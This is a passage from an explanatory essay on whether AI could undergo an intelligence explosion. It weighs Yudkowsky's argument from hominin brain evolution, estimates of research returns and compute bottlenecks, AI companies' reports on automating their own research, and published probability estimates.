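Yudkowsky puts 3.2 million years between *Australopithecus* and *Homo erectus* and 1.8 million between *Homo erectus* and *Homo sapiens*. If returns had fallen steeply, he argues, the second step should have taken much longer than the first, perhaps ten times as long. He raises the objection that he has only picked three names, and that far more improvement may have happened in the first interval. He answers that campfires, preserved tools and throat shapes suited to speech suggest steady or slightly accelerating progress, but he admits that this is hand-waving.

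Brain volumes allow a better check. Average brain volume rose by a factor of 1.85 in about 1.9 million years from *Australopithecus afarensis* to the Kenyan *Homo ergaster*, which many researchers count as early *Homo erectus*. It rose by a factor of 1.82 in about 1.5 million years from *Homo ergaster* to the *Homo sapiens* of the last ice age. So the second near-doubling was, if anything, slightly faster.

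Yudkowsky argues that the growth of hominin brains is evidence that their design improved too, although a larger brain isn't necessarily a better one. Selection should divide an animal's energy so that a little more of it brings the same benefit in the brain as in the immune system. Suppose a mutation lets the brain do the same work with 19% of the body's energy instead of 20%. If extra thinking brought little benefit, the brain should then shrink and save the energy. Hominin brains grew instead, so better organisation must have made additional brain tissue more worthwhile. This resembles the Jevons paradox in economics, in which people may, for example, use so much more lighting when it becomes cheaper that they spend more on it in total.

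The recent shrinkage is a problem for this argument, because we would expect it if returns were diminishing. Tattersall and colleagues suggest that it followed a switch to symbolic thought, which they date to roughly 100,000 years ago and attribute to the invention of language. They think symbolic thought gave better results with less brain tissue. Yudkowsky accepts that the benefit of extra thinking, or of extra tissue, may have levelled off recently. But that could happen without better designs becoming harder to find. If Tattersall and colleagues' speculative explanation is right, one of the greatest improvements came last and reduced the energy the brain needs.

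Yudkowsky also thinks that if returns had fallen steeply, other species could have caught up with humans. Full grammar should have taken far longer to evolve than simple speech, giving chimpanzees time to develop simple speech of their own. Humans are instead far ahead of every other species in intelligence, whereas many species are poisonous and none is far ahead of all the others.

Fossil evidence weakens this part of the case. Humans had near-equals until Neanderthals disappeared about 40,000 years ago, and Tattersall and colleagues think that *Homo sapiens* eliminated its hominin competitors. That could explain why humans have no near-equals today, whatever the returns were. But brains grew larger separately in at least three lineages, in Asia, Europe and Africa, so the growth is less likely to have depended on one extremely lucky mutation. The lineages may still have shared an ancestor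 whose brain was unusually easy to enlarge.

Human and chimpanzee brains have almost the same overall structure. Yudkowsky thinks selection on hominin brains probably became much stronger, but there was still too little time for a largely new organ to evolve. Mutations that depend on each other have to spread in sequence, and only a few hundred thousand generations separate us from our common ancestor with chimpanzees. Most of our lead over chimpanzees must therefore come from fairly small changes to an ape's brain, or from what those changes made possible.

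### Why ever smaller gains would have stalled

A sceptic might say that each later mutation brought a smaller gain. Yudkowsky thinks the mathematics of fixation nearly rules this out, because a mutation's advantage determines both its chance of reaching the whole population and how long it takes. These are the figures for a population of 500,000 with 25-year generations:

| Reproductive advantage | Chance of fixation | Time to fixation |
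|---|---|---|
| 3% | 6% | 22,000 years |
| 0.3% | 0.6% | 220,000 years |
| 0.03% | 0.06% | 2.2 million years |

A mutation with a 0.03% advantage that arose in an early *Homo erectus* would typically still be spreading today, if it had survived at all. If mutations arise at the same rate but their advantage is ten times smaller, a tenth as many spread through the population and each adds a tenth of the benefit, so fitness rises a hundred times more slowly.

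However, this limit concerns reproductive advantage and not intelligence. We can write a mutation's advantage as

*s* = β × *c*

where *c* is the gain in ability and β is the reproductive benefit of each unit of ability. If β rises tenfold, *c* can fall to a tenth without changing *s*. Evolution then continues at the same pace while each mutation improves the brain less.

Yudkowsky admits two such exceptions. One is runaway sexual selection, in which everyone prefers partners who seem even slightly cleverer, so small differences in intelligence lead to large differences in number of offspring. He points out that a machine working on a scientific problem isn't disproportionately rewarded for being slightly better.

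The second exception is rising selection pressure. Competition among scorpions may depend on armour, but the more hominins used their brains, the more their competition depended on intelligence. If selection on brains became a thousand times stronger after *Homo erectus*, the last 1.8 million years contained as much selection as 1.8 billion years at the old rate. Yudkowsky replies that every mutation still needed a worthwhile advantage, so this much selection should have made humans vastly more intelligent than chimpanzees. Steady returns on a growing amount of selection would then explain the apparent acceleration.

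His reply works if selection became stronger because people differed more in intelligence, but not if β, the benefit of being clever, rose. In that case, a mutation that added little ability could still have a worthwhile advantage. So the mathematics doesn't rule out a steep fall in returns if β rose just as steeply.

### A change of target

In 2018 the AI researcher Paul Christiano gave a reason to think this benefit did change, which Richard Ngo's *Continuing the takeoffs debate* quotes at length. He argued that chimpanzees did not evolve under selection for technology, science or the accumulation of culture, so simple changes might have made them much better at all three without selection favouring those changes. Selection doesn't favour traits for their future benefits, and an individual gains little from passing knowledge to the next generation. Once circumstances changed and these abilities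 became advantageous, they could improve quickly. AI developers want useful systems from the start, so Christiano expects AI's usefulness to rise more smoothly.

Much of the fossil record fits his premise. Australopiths were probably making stone tools before 2.8 million years ago, but their brains did not grow in response. *Homo naledi* lived about 300,000 years ago and had a brain of 512 millilitres, and *Homo floresiensis* lived about 100,000 years ago and had a brain of 426 millilitres. Larger brains were evidently not a net advantage everywhere.

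Gingerich also infers that brain size typically changed by 0.15 standard deviations per generation, more than a thousand times the long-run rate. If every change had been an increase, brains could have grown from the size of *Australopithecus afarensis* to that of ice-age *Homo sapiens* in about 80 generations, or 2,000 years. Selection could hardly have sustained that pace, and some of the variation may come from differences between populations. But the difficulty of producing larger brains seems unlikely to be the reason the growth took three million years. Selection probably didn't favour larger brains for much of that time. If so, the dates are weaker evidence about how hard it is to improve a brain than Yudkowsky assumes.

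*My Thoughts on Takeoff Speeds* objects that a change in what evolution selected for doesn't explain away the jump. Natural selection proceeds in small steps, without foresight. If it still reached a point where small changes greatly increased ability, such points exist, and people who look for them should be at least as likely to find them. A commenter answers that selection for general intelligence may have started late and then made fast but continuous progress, which would tell us little about AI. The commenter is right that the evolutionary record doesn't establish a jump, but it suggests that fairly small changes to a brain can eventually have enormous effects.

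Christiano's argument also depends on AI developers finding the simple improvements that selection missed. Ngo assigns a 50% probability to the claim that simple changes would have made chimpanzees or other animals much better at accumulating culture, and 30% to the claim that people will continually pursue every simple but powerful change to AI. He says both questions are very difficult to define precisely. AI researchers have overlooked important ideas before. Most of the field dismissed neural networks after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons* in 1969. Developers may also train systems on whatever is easy to measure and hope that the skills carry over to other tasks, and they could then miss simple improvements, as evolution did. Christiano's reply therefore weakens the case for a sudden jump in AI, but it provides little evidence about how large the gains could eventually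 be.

### What culture contributed

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich and others attribute most of human success to accumulated culture. In one experiment that Henrich discusses, children aged two and a half did about as well as chimpanzees on problems of space, quantity and cause, but were much better at learning from others. Henrich has also argued that Tasmanians lost complex tools after rising seas cut them off from Australia, because too few people remained to preserve difficult skills. Other researchers dispute this.

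Changes to the brain can explain little of the most recent and most dramatic part of the human lead over other animals. *Homo sapiens* existed by about 230,000 years ago, but clear signs of symbolic thought appear only around 100,000 years ago. Farming, writing and science all came within roughly the last 12,000 years, when brains were no longer growing. Yudkowsky mentions a claim that human genes have changed up to a hundred times faster since farming began, but he thinks much of that change involved traits such as digesting milk.

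Culture could also turn a small improvement in individuals into a large one for the group. Ngo cites experiments by Lewis and Laland which suggest that the value of culture rises very steeply with the accuracy of copying. If each learner copies a skill correctly with probability *p*, the first failure comes on average after

1/(1 − *p*)

attempts. That is 10 attempts at 90% accuracy, 20 at 95% and 100 at 99%. A slightly better learner could thus make it possible to accumulate far more knowledge, and would gain more from learning as there was more to learn. This is another way in which β could have risen during human evolution.

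If culture explains most of the lead, AI may not be able to repeat the gain, because language models already learn from human writing much of what culture took thousands of years to accumulate. Yudkowsky doubts that we have already had most of the benefit of sharing knowledge, though he considers the possibility that going from no sharing to a little was worth far more than going from a little to perfect sharing would be. The printing press brought large gains long after writing did, and AI systems could copy whole skills between them, which people can't do. He also thinks that chimpanzees who could transfer skills directly between their brains would probably still never understand linear algebra. Culture and individual ability depend on each other, so we can't neatly separate their contributions.

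Quintin Pope explains in *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* why the jump might have been specific to evolution. Each animal learns from scratch through billions of small steps, then dies, and the genes change only slightly before the next one starts. Progress had to speed up once learners could build on what earlier ones had learned. Pope argues that AI training doesn't work this way. A smaller jump of the same kind is still possible if AI systems that now lose what they learn during a task become able to keep and share it.

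### More neurons or a better design

Suzana Herculano-Houzel's neuron counts help separate the effects of scale and design. The human brain has 86 billion neurons, about as many as expected for a primate brain of its size, so in this respect it is an ordinary primate brain made larger. At the same density, roughly 65 million neurons per millilitre, *Australopithecus afarensis* would have had about 29 billion neurons, *Homo erectus* 62 billion and Neanderthals 91 billion.

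Yudkowsky nevertheless thinks that most of the improvement was in the design. Strong selection can quickly change the size of an organ, he argues, so if a larger ape brain had been enough, *Homo sapiens* would have evolved much sooner. Gingerich's rates support the claim that size can change quickly. But if Herculano-Houzel is right that our ancestors needed cooked food to support more neurons, a shortage of food could have kept brain growth slow even if no new design was necessary.

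But brain size alone does not explain intelligence. An African elephant has about three times as many neurons as a person, but nearly all of them are in the cerebellum, which helps coordinate movement. Its cerebral cortex has only about a third as many neurons as ours. Neanderthals had slightly larger brains on average than people today but left no comparable technology, although culture might explain that difference. Among living people, Yudkowsky reports a correlation of only about 0.3 between brain size and measured IQ, and childhood nutrition or disease may account for part of that correlation.

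If humans are more intelligent than apes mostly because their brains are larger, then roughly three times as much hardware was enough to turn an ape-like mind into a human one. This would be encouraging for developers who can buy more chips, but it would not show that better software is easy to find. If the difference is mostly due to brain design, then small genetic changes could greatly improve the software. Either way, human intelligence did not require a brain a hundred times as large as an ape's, which counts against theories in which every modest gain in intelligence needs exponentially more hardware.

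### A search that never used its own results

Natural selection never used the brains it had produced to design the next ones, and people have hardly done so either. Farming, science and computers have multiplied what we can do, but nobody has used them to build larger brains or faster neurons. Yudkowsky therefore expects an AI system that can improve its own design to progress much faster than evolution or human history would suggest.

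Suppose a blind search starts with one unit of ability and adds one unit per period. After ten periods, ability is 11. If the pace of the search is instead proportional to ability at the start of each period, ability doubles each period and reaches 1,024. Growth in the second case is still only steadily exponential, with a returns parameter *r* of exactly 1.

We can't tell from the fossils whether *r* would be higher than that for machines. Average brain volume increased 3.4-fold between *Australopithecus afarensis* and the *Homo sapiens* of the last ice age. If we use volume as a measure of ability and years as a measure of cumulative effort, *r* is about 1.4 counting from the split with chimpanzees six million years ago, and about 200 counting from the first nervous systems 600 million years ago. The second figure is much higher because the last few million years add so little to the total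 effort. Neither starting point is clearly right, and brain volume is a poor measure of ability, so estimates of *r* for machines have to come from AI research.

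## How strong the feedback is in AI research

In AI research, we have at least rough figures for how fast software efficiency and the research effort behind it have grown, which are the two parts of *r*. Published estimates of *r* fall on both sides of 1, so we can't tell from them whether progress would accelerate once AI systems did all the research. Most also leave out a possible shortage of chips for experiments, which could stop the acceleration even if *r* were well above 1.

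### Dividing one growth rate by another

If software efficiency grows at a steady rate for years, the gain from extra research effort (*p*) and the rising difficulty of finding ideas (*b*) must be cancelling out:

*p* × growth rate of effort = *b* × growth rate of efficiency

Rearranging gives

*r* = *p*/*b* = growth rate of efficiency ÷ growth rate of effort

Each growth rate is the natural logarithm of the factor by which a quantity grows in a year. If efficiency triples every year while the number of researchers doubles, *r* is ln 3 / ln 2, or about 1.6.

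Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) call this the naive method in *Estimating Idea Production*. Real progress fluctuates and sometimes jumps, so they also develop statistical methods that allow for both. One of their cases is Stockfish, a chess program that its developers updated frequently between 2013 and 2024. Newer versions need less computation to play equally well, and efficiency jumped in 2020, when Stockfish began to use neural networks. They estimate that *r* is 0.83 for chess.

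Later estimates are mostly higher. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson (Forethought, 2025) compared doubling times in several areas of software with the growth in research inputs. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill measured effort by the number of people publishing papers in a field. The newest estimate is in Karthik Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026).

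| Source | Field | Central estimate of *r* | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Eth and Davidson | several areas of software | none given | 1 to 4 |
| *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* | computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
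| Tadepalli | mainly language models | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |

Tadepalli's method shows where the uncertainty comes from. He put the growth in staff at leading AI companies at 0.86 per year, a factor of about 2.4. For efficiency he pooled four measurements, which give very different results if we divide each one by 0.86:

| What became more efficient | Gain per year | Growth rate | Implied *r* |
|---|---|---|---|
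| Running a model that reaches a fixed score on science questions | 3.2-fold | 1.17 | 1.36 |
| Training a language model to a fixed level of performance | 2.7-fold | 0.99 | 1.15 |
| Training an image classifier to a fixed level of performance | 2.5-fold | 0.92 | 1.07 |
| Training language models, counting only improvements that help equally at every scale | 1.1-fold | 0.09 | 0.10 |

Tadepalli considers the first row the most relevant, because the computing needed to run a model determines how many AI researchers a fixed number of chips can support. But that row's figure comes from a small set of openly available models over about a year and a half. The last row would be the right one if past improvements had worked only because companies kept making their training runs larger. The pooled figure is 0.92, which gives an *r* of 1.07. In Tadepalli's model, knowing the true rate of efficiency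 progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether progress accelerates, more than knowing all the other inputs together would.

### Who gets credit for the progress

The growth in effort is hard to measure too. For chess, Erdil and colleagues note that one could count the people who work on the best programs or everyone who researches game-playing software. A young specialty usually grows faster than the field around it. If efficiency and the specialty both doubled every year while the wider field doubled every three years, *r* would be 1 by the narrow count and 3 by the broad one.

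They also report that many measures of effort fail a more basic test, which is to explain past progress better than a formula that ignores effort. In such cases, we cannot tell from the data whether additional researchers made any difference.

AI companies added chips as they added staff, so an estimate that counts only people attributes to them some of the progress that came from the chips. Chan and colleagues point out that this makes *r* look higher than it would be if the number of chips were fixed. If staff and chips grew at the same rate and contributed equally to research, an *r* of 1.89 for the two together would be about 0.95 for labour alone. If labour contributed a third instead, it would be 0.63.

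Ho and Whitfill's results show a sign of this. Their central estimates, averaged over three fields, are 1.40 for *p* and 1.01 for *b*. A *p* of 1.40 means that twice as many researchers make progress 2.6 times as fast. We would expect them to duplicate some of each other's work, which would make the speedup less than twofold. Growing computation is a plausible explanation for the high *p*.

The value of *p* also affects how quickly progress speeds up. Using these averages and today's pace, at which efficiency doubles every 4.5 months, Chan and colleagues calculate that progress would become ten times faster in about 17 months. If *p* were 0.7 and *b* were 0.5, *r* would still be about 1.4, but the same speedup would take about 31 months.

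Other omissions make *r* look too low. Most estimates leave out improvements that developers make after the main training run, such as teaching a model to use tools. They also treat a better researcher as equivalent to some number of ordinary ones. If no number of ordinary researchers could replace an outstanding one, an improvement in ability would add more to research than the formula implies.

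### Ideas that cost more each time

Many sceptics start from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, by Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb (2020). They compared progress with research effort in several industries and found that steady progress took more and more effort. By 2014, doubling the number of transistors on a chip took about 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

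But the same figures imply a high *r* of about 5, because the number of transistors doubled about 21 times in those 43 years while research effort doubled only about four times. Bloom and his co-authors' figures for the whole US economy imply an *r* of only about 0.3. Ideas became harder to find in both cases, so we can't infer from that alone whether *r* is above 1. Chip research also used more and better equipment over time, and they measured effort by spending, which includes equipment. The *r* for labour alone would therefore be lower than 5.

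The philosopher David Thorstad uses this evidence in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis*. He argues that an explosion requires fast growth to continue over several orders of magnitude, and that such a strong claim needs strong evidence. He expects growth to slow down instead, for four reasons:

- Good ideas get harder to find.
- The slowest part of a process limits the whole.
- Hardware is approaching physical limits.
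- Exponential growth in computing power has brought only steady gains in tasks such as chess and weather forecasting.

One reply to the first reason is that the industries Bloom and his co-authors studied had to train and hire every additional researcher, while automated research would enlarge its own workforce. Chan and colleagues estimate that, after full automation, even the current pace of efficiency improvements would multiply the AI workforce by a hundred within months or years. The number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much. This reply answers Thorstad only if *r* is above 1.

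The argument from steady gains depends on the scale used to measure them. Chess ratings are logarithmic, so a lead of 400 points means odds of about 10 to 1 and a lead of 800 points means about 100 to 1. If a program gains 400 points every decade, its odds against a fixed opponent grow exponentially even though its rating rises in a straight line. We can't tell from that line whether returns are diminishing unless we also know how much each point adds to the next round of research.

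Thorstad's demand that growth last is harder to answer. The estimates of *r* describe only past progress. For growth to last, *r* would have to stay above 1 through many more doublings, but it must eventually fall as software approaches its limits. His argument therefore counts more against an explosion of many orders of magnitude than against a shorter burst of fast progress.

### Design problems that take exponential time

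One of Kruel's readers, who objected that self-improvement involves tasks such as laying out circuits, was describing a different kind of rising difficulty. Suppose that finding the exact solution to a design problem with *n* parts takes 2^*n* steps. A machine a thousand times faster can then handle only 10 more parts in the same time, and a machine a million times faster only 20 more. If every improvement in AI required an exact solution to a larger problem of this kind, progress would soon become extremely slow.

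There is good evidence that real cases may be much easier than the worst ones. In 2006 a team that included the mathematician William Cook found the shortest possible route through 85,900 points on a computer chip, even though no computer could ever check all the possible routes one by one. Much larger problems are manageable if a nearly perfect answer is good enough. For a map of 1.9 million places, people have found a route that is at most 0.05% longer than the shortest one.

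Training neural networks is a good example. Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest proved in 1988 that finding settings that fit a set of examples belongs to this family of hard problems, even for a network of three artificial neurons. Engineers still manage to train networks with hundreds of billions of adjustable numbers, because they need good settings, not perfect ones, and because real data are not designed to be as difficult as possible.

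Some problems seem to be hard in typical cases, and modern encryption depends on them. Nobody has shown that finding better learning algorithms is one of these problems. Natural selection was subject to the same mathematical limits and still produced the human brain, so the argument from computational hardness gives little reason to expect a barrier, at least up to the human level.

### Experiments need chips

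A shortage of chips is a more serious obstacle. According to figures in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, OpenAI used only about 10% of its research computation in 2024 for final training runs and about 90% for experiments and other work that did not go directly into released models.How much a shortage of chips would hold back a larger workforce depends on how well thinking can replace experiments. Economists often describe this with a formula in which labour and chips each start at 1 and, in this example, matter equally:

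research effort = (½ × labour^ρ + ½ × chips^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The elasticity of substitution is σ = 1/(1 − ρ). If chips become 1% cheaper relative to labour, a company that minimises its costs will use σ% more chips per worker. When σ is below 1, more labour alone can't raise research effort above a fixed limit. The table shows the factor by which research effort rises when labour increases and the number of chips stays the same.

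| σ | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times | 1,000,000 times | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 24 | 32 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | 1,000 | no limit |
| 2 | 4.3 | 270 | 250,000 | no limit |

The second row corresponds to a ρ of −0.2, which Tom Davidson discusses in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*. He notes that even an unlimited supply of superintelligent AI systems would make software progress only about 30 times as fast. Years of progress would still happen within months for a while, but runaway progress on a fixed supply of chips would be impossible unless ideas got easier to find. A σ of 0.5 would rule out even a threefold speed-up.

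In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate σ from how AI companies changed their mix of researchers and computation as relative prices changed. In their main model, researchers and computation are strong substitutes, so an explosion could go ahead without more chips. Their other model accounts for companies needing larger experiments as their largest systems grow. In that model, σ is about 0, so additional researchers achieve almost nothing without more computation. Their data on wages and research computation are limited, and the later paper on recursive self-improvement, which they co-wrote, calls the results inconclusive.

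Critics of the bottleneck argument point to the history of computing. The amount of computation per researcher has changed by orders of magnitude, and a shortage of researchers or computation has never stopped progress. This is good evidence against a very low σ in the simple model. It is weaker evidence against the model with large experiments, because companies keep increasing the size of their largest training runs and can still afford only a few experiments of that size.

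Better software can also reduce the computation an experiment needs. If efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers and twice as many experiments that reach a given level of performance. This solves the problem as long as small experiments remain informative. But if developers use the gain to train more capable systems on the same chips, a full-size experiment takes as much computation as before, so they can't run any more of them.

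The strength of the feedback therefore depends largely on how much researchers can learn from small experiments. Chan and colleagues note that developers can already extrapolate some results from very small training runs, and more research might improve such predictions. But the case of the transformer suggests that small tests can badly understate the value of an important invention.

Data could also run short. Chan and colleagues cite a projection that after 2028 the supply of text on the internet will grow too slowly to support the current rate of progress. In mathematics and programming, AI systems can learn from their own attempts, which can be checked automatically. This method also suits AI research, since an agent can change a program and measure the result. In biology, where a laboratory test may take weeks, new data would arrive much more slowly.

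### The tasks that remain for people

All these estimates of *r* apply most directly to research without people. Tadepalli instead models a period when AI can do a growing share of research tasks and people do the rest. Even with unlimited computation, the tasks that only people can do then limit the speed of research:

greatest possible speed-up = 1/(share left to people)^(1/(1 − σ))

Here σ measures how well one research task can replace another. If σ is 0, no task can replace another, and research can become at most twice as fast when half of the work is automated and ten times as fast when 90% is. Tadepalli uses a σ of 0.61, which raises these limits to about 6 times and 370 times. People still move to the remaining tasks, but the abundant output of the automated tasks also makes up for some of the shortfall in the others.

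In this model, progress accelerates only if efficiency and capability (the share of research tasks that AI can do) both improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, people remain the bottleneck, and if only capability improves, the same amount of AI labour has to cover more tasks.

Tadepalli estimates the growth in capability from tests by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR measures a task's length by the time a skilled person takes, and finds the length at which an AI system succeeds half the time. This length has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. From the lengths of METR's test tasks, Tadepalli infers that each doubling automates 60% of the remaining human work. After removing the part of the trend that came from larger training runs, he gets a return of 3.45 for capability, compared with 1.07 for efficiency. Progress needs both returns to be above 1.

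He then varied all the inputs within the ranges that published evidence supports. Both returns were above 1 in 49% of 200,000 simulations, and efficiency was the lower of the two in 80%. Tadepalli stresses that 49% is not the probability of an explosion, because the data are too poor to provide one. His figure for capability is especially uncertain because it depends on the assumption that real research consists of tasks like METR's. The model also leaves out chips for experiments and the possibility that AI systems become better than any person at choosing what to investigate.

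Automation could also cause a burst of progress that soon ends. Suppose two processes each use half of the computation needed to train a model, and AI is good at improving only one of them. Even if AI cuts the computation for that process by a factor of a million, the whole training run will still need about half as much computation as before. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* calls such a burst a growth spurt. It predicts that AI will help most where results are easy to check, for example in making existing models run faster, and less in designing new types of model.

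### What AI companies report

The best-known measurements of AI doing AI research come from the companies that build it. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company added to its software in May, up from a few per cent early in 2025. Its engineers were adding about eight times as many lines of code per day as in 2024. Anthropic also tested whether Claude could choose the next step in a research project. Claude models from 2025 beat human researchers half the time, and Claude Mythos Preview beat them 64% of the time in April 2026.

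In September, Marina Favaro and Phillie Wright of Anthropic published a broader measure. They divided the company's model research into 378 kinds of task, weighted each by the staff time it took and rated how far AI had automated it. The share of work that Claude leads, with people supervising only at a high level, rose from about 1% early in the year to 26% in August. Anthropic used its own models for the ratings and did not publish the list of tasks, so outsiders can't check the figure.

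OpenAI announced in the same month that, by its own measurements, it had an "automated research intern". It meant a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, with people directing it and setting priorities. More than half of the successful agent tasks that took four to eight hours still needed a person to intervene. Willison (2026) describes an OpenAI chart in which the median researcher's daily spending on coding agents rose from almost nothing in February to about $600 in late August. This spending shows that OpenAI considers the agents useful, but it measures effort rather than progress.

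### More automation at the same pace

A company can automate much more of its research without making progress much faster. By the formula above, if AI did 26% of all research tasks at no cost, research would be at most 1.35 times as fast if no task could replace another, and about 2.2 times as fast with Tadepalli's σ. The need to supervise the work Claude leads lowers these figures, while Claude's help with the other 74% of tasks raises them. It is therefore not surprising that Anthropic, in its system card for Claude Opus 5.5, also from September 2026, found no sustained doubling of its rate of progress due to AI. AI could still have sped up progress by less than a factor of two.

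The writer Ramez Naam makes a similar argument in *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (September 2026). He reads the results on OpenAI's real research tasks as flat, despite the rapid rise in other measures. This is a reason to doubt that better test scores lead directly to faster research, but it is weaker evidence that AI contributes nothing to progress. If *r* is 1 and research effort has to triple every year to keep efficiency growing at a steady rate, AI could supply most of the additional effort without any visible acceleration.

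Another reason for a gap between automation and progress is that AI may take over the easiest work first. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent to an apple-picking robot that reaches only the lower branches. The robot can pick a lot of fruit at first, but people have to pick the rest.

METR tested agents on a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. People had made training 33 times faster in 82 steps. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become more expensive than humans* reports that each 1% gain took roughly 16 hours of human work, most of it spent on ideas that failed. At that rate, the 33-fold improvement took about three working years. METR then gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to improve a version that people had already optimised thoroughly, and the models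 made only small contributions. The test was demanding because the easy improvements had already been made, but an intelligence explosion would also depend on finding improvements beyond that point.

### How much each improvement would have to help

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* offers a way to compare these reports with the threshold for acceleration. It measures ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one score. Raising the score by one point takes about 15% more training computation, or a similar improvement in software efficiency. The paper sets *r* at about 1, because efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. Each point therefore takes about 15% more cumulative research. The feedback sustains itself only if a system that scores one point higher makes research at least 15% more productive.

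Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8, the score rose by 16 points. Anthropic's staff estimated in a survey that Claude had made them about four times as productive. If Claude had no effect on their productivity at the start of that period, their estimate implies a gain of about 9% per point. A gain of 15% per point would have made them roughly ten times as productive over the whole period. Cunningham and his co-authors conclude that the feedback was not yet strong enough to sustain acceleration.

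The fourfold figure is probably too high. Technical workers surveyed by METR reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, and a twofold gain would be only about 4% per point. Research also depends on more than people's own productivity, since faster engineers still have to wait for experiments.

The threshold is just as uncertain, because it depends on *r*. If *r* were 1.89, Ho and Whitfill's estimate for language models, the threshold would be about 8% per point, so a true gain of 9% would be enough. If productivity doubled, the feedback would still fall well short.

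A second way to estimate the strength of the feedback doesn't rely on surveys. The paper cites older measurements suggesting that one extra point on the index is worth as much as 15 to 30% more copies of an AI researcher. An extra point would then raise total research effort by 15% only if AI labour accounted for between half and all of research spending. Companies do not publish this share, but the paper assumes that it is still low. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computation going to internal coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months, so AI labour's share of spending may not stay low for long.

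These averages may also hide a recent increase. The step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2, and Chan and colleagues think the gains from newer systems are probably approaching the threshold. In a note for METR (2026), two of them call the calculation "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

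## Estimates of the probability

A rapid acceleration that researchers can't rule out could have a probability of 2% or 60%. Published estimates range from less than 1% to near certainty, but much of that spread comes from people estimating different events. Some people estimate the probability assuming that machines can already do AI research, while others include the chance that nobody builds such machines.

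### Individual judgements

Good's "unquestionably" amounts to a probability of 100%, given that an ultraintelligent machine already exists. In 2010, Chalmers gave no percentage and concluded only that an explosion was not out of the question. He expected the main obstacles to be motives rather than abilities, since people or machines might choose not to build better machines.

In *Why an Intelligence Explosion might be a Low-Priority Global Risk*, Kruel doubted that the probability is "easily larger than 1%". He was mainly denying that anyone could be confident of a higher figure, rather than estimating that the probability is below 1%. One of his reasons was that an AI system would have to obtain chips and factories before it was intelligent enough to do so easily. That obstacle has become much smaller, because AI companies now buy the chips. Chan and colleagues note that these companies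 are investing a larger share of the US economy than went to the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme combined.

In 2008, Hanson estimated a less than 1% chance that a single hand-coded AI would suddenly go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. He understood Yudkowsky's estimate to be above 10%. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts in which they argued about it.

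Hanson starts from tools that help people improve other tools. He counts no more than three times in history when such mutual improvement substantially changed the growth of the world economy. Douglas Engelbart's team came closest to attempting it deliberately. In the 1960s the team built the computer mouse, hypertext and video conferencing, and used its own tools to develop better ones. It lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson thinks a few more key insights would not have saved it, because good tools also need thousands of small insights from a large community.

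Yudkowsky replied that each gain improved the next more directly for human brains than for Engelbart's team, which is why brains took over the world and the team didn't. This is fair, since Engelbart's tools helped people work but left the research to them. An AI system that does the research itself could also supply many of Hanson's small insights.

Hanson's "less than 1%" applies only to one system or team suddenly overtaking everyone else, not to rapid progress across a whole industry. He has also predicted a world economy with a doubling time between one month and one year, which would count as an explosion under several definitions.

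### A probability from a simulation

In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden estimate a 60% chance that, once AI systems can do all AI research, better software compresses more than three years of progress into less than one. They estimate a 20% chance that it compresses more than ten years of progress into less than one. A year of progress here includes the gains companies normally get from adding chips, although the explosion itself comes from software.

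These figures come from running a growth model many times, with each uncertain input drawn at random from a range, and counting how often the result passed the threshold. The initial speed-up ranges from 2 to 32, the returns parameter *r* from 0.4 to 3.6, and headroom from 6 to 16 orders of magnitude. The draws for the speed-up and *r* are uniform on a log scale, so a speed-up between 2 and 4 is as likely as one between 16 and 32. As a result, *r* is greater than 1 in about 58% of draws.

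The growth formula used earlier gives a rough idea of individual draws. Suppose *p* is 0.7 and *r* falls steadily to zero at the limit. If software normally improves threefold a year and computing power fourfold, a normal year of progress is a twelvefold gain. At the middle values (a speed-up of 8, an *r* of 1.2 and a headroom of 11 orders of magnitude), the first year brings 3.9 normal years of progress. The table shows the effect of changing one input at a time.

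| Input | Low value | Progress in the first year | High value | Progress in the first year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up | 2 | 1.0 years | 32 | 6.1 years |
| *r* at the start | 0.4 | 0.9 years | 3.6 | 10.1 years |
| Headroom, in orders of magnitude | 6 | 3.0 years | 16 | 4.6 years |

*r* makes the most difference and headroom the least, though headroom matters more for the 20% figure. That is because ten years of twelvefold annual gains require almost 11 orders of magnitude of headroom, and nearly half of the headroom range is below that.

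These percentages depend on the ranges that Davidson and Houlden chose. If the top of the range for *r* were 1.8 instead of 3.6, *r* would exceed 1 in only 39% of draws. The simulation also can't measure the probability that the formula itself is wrong.

### What AI researchers answer

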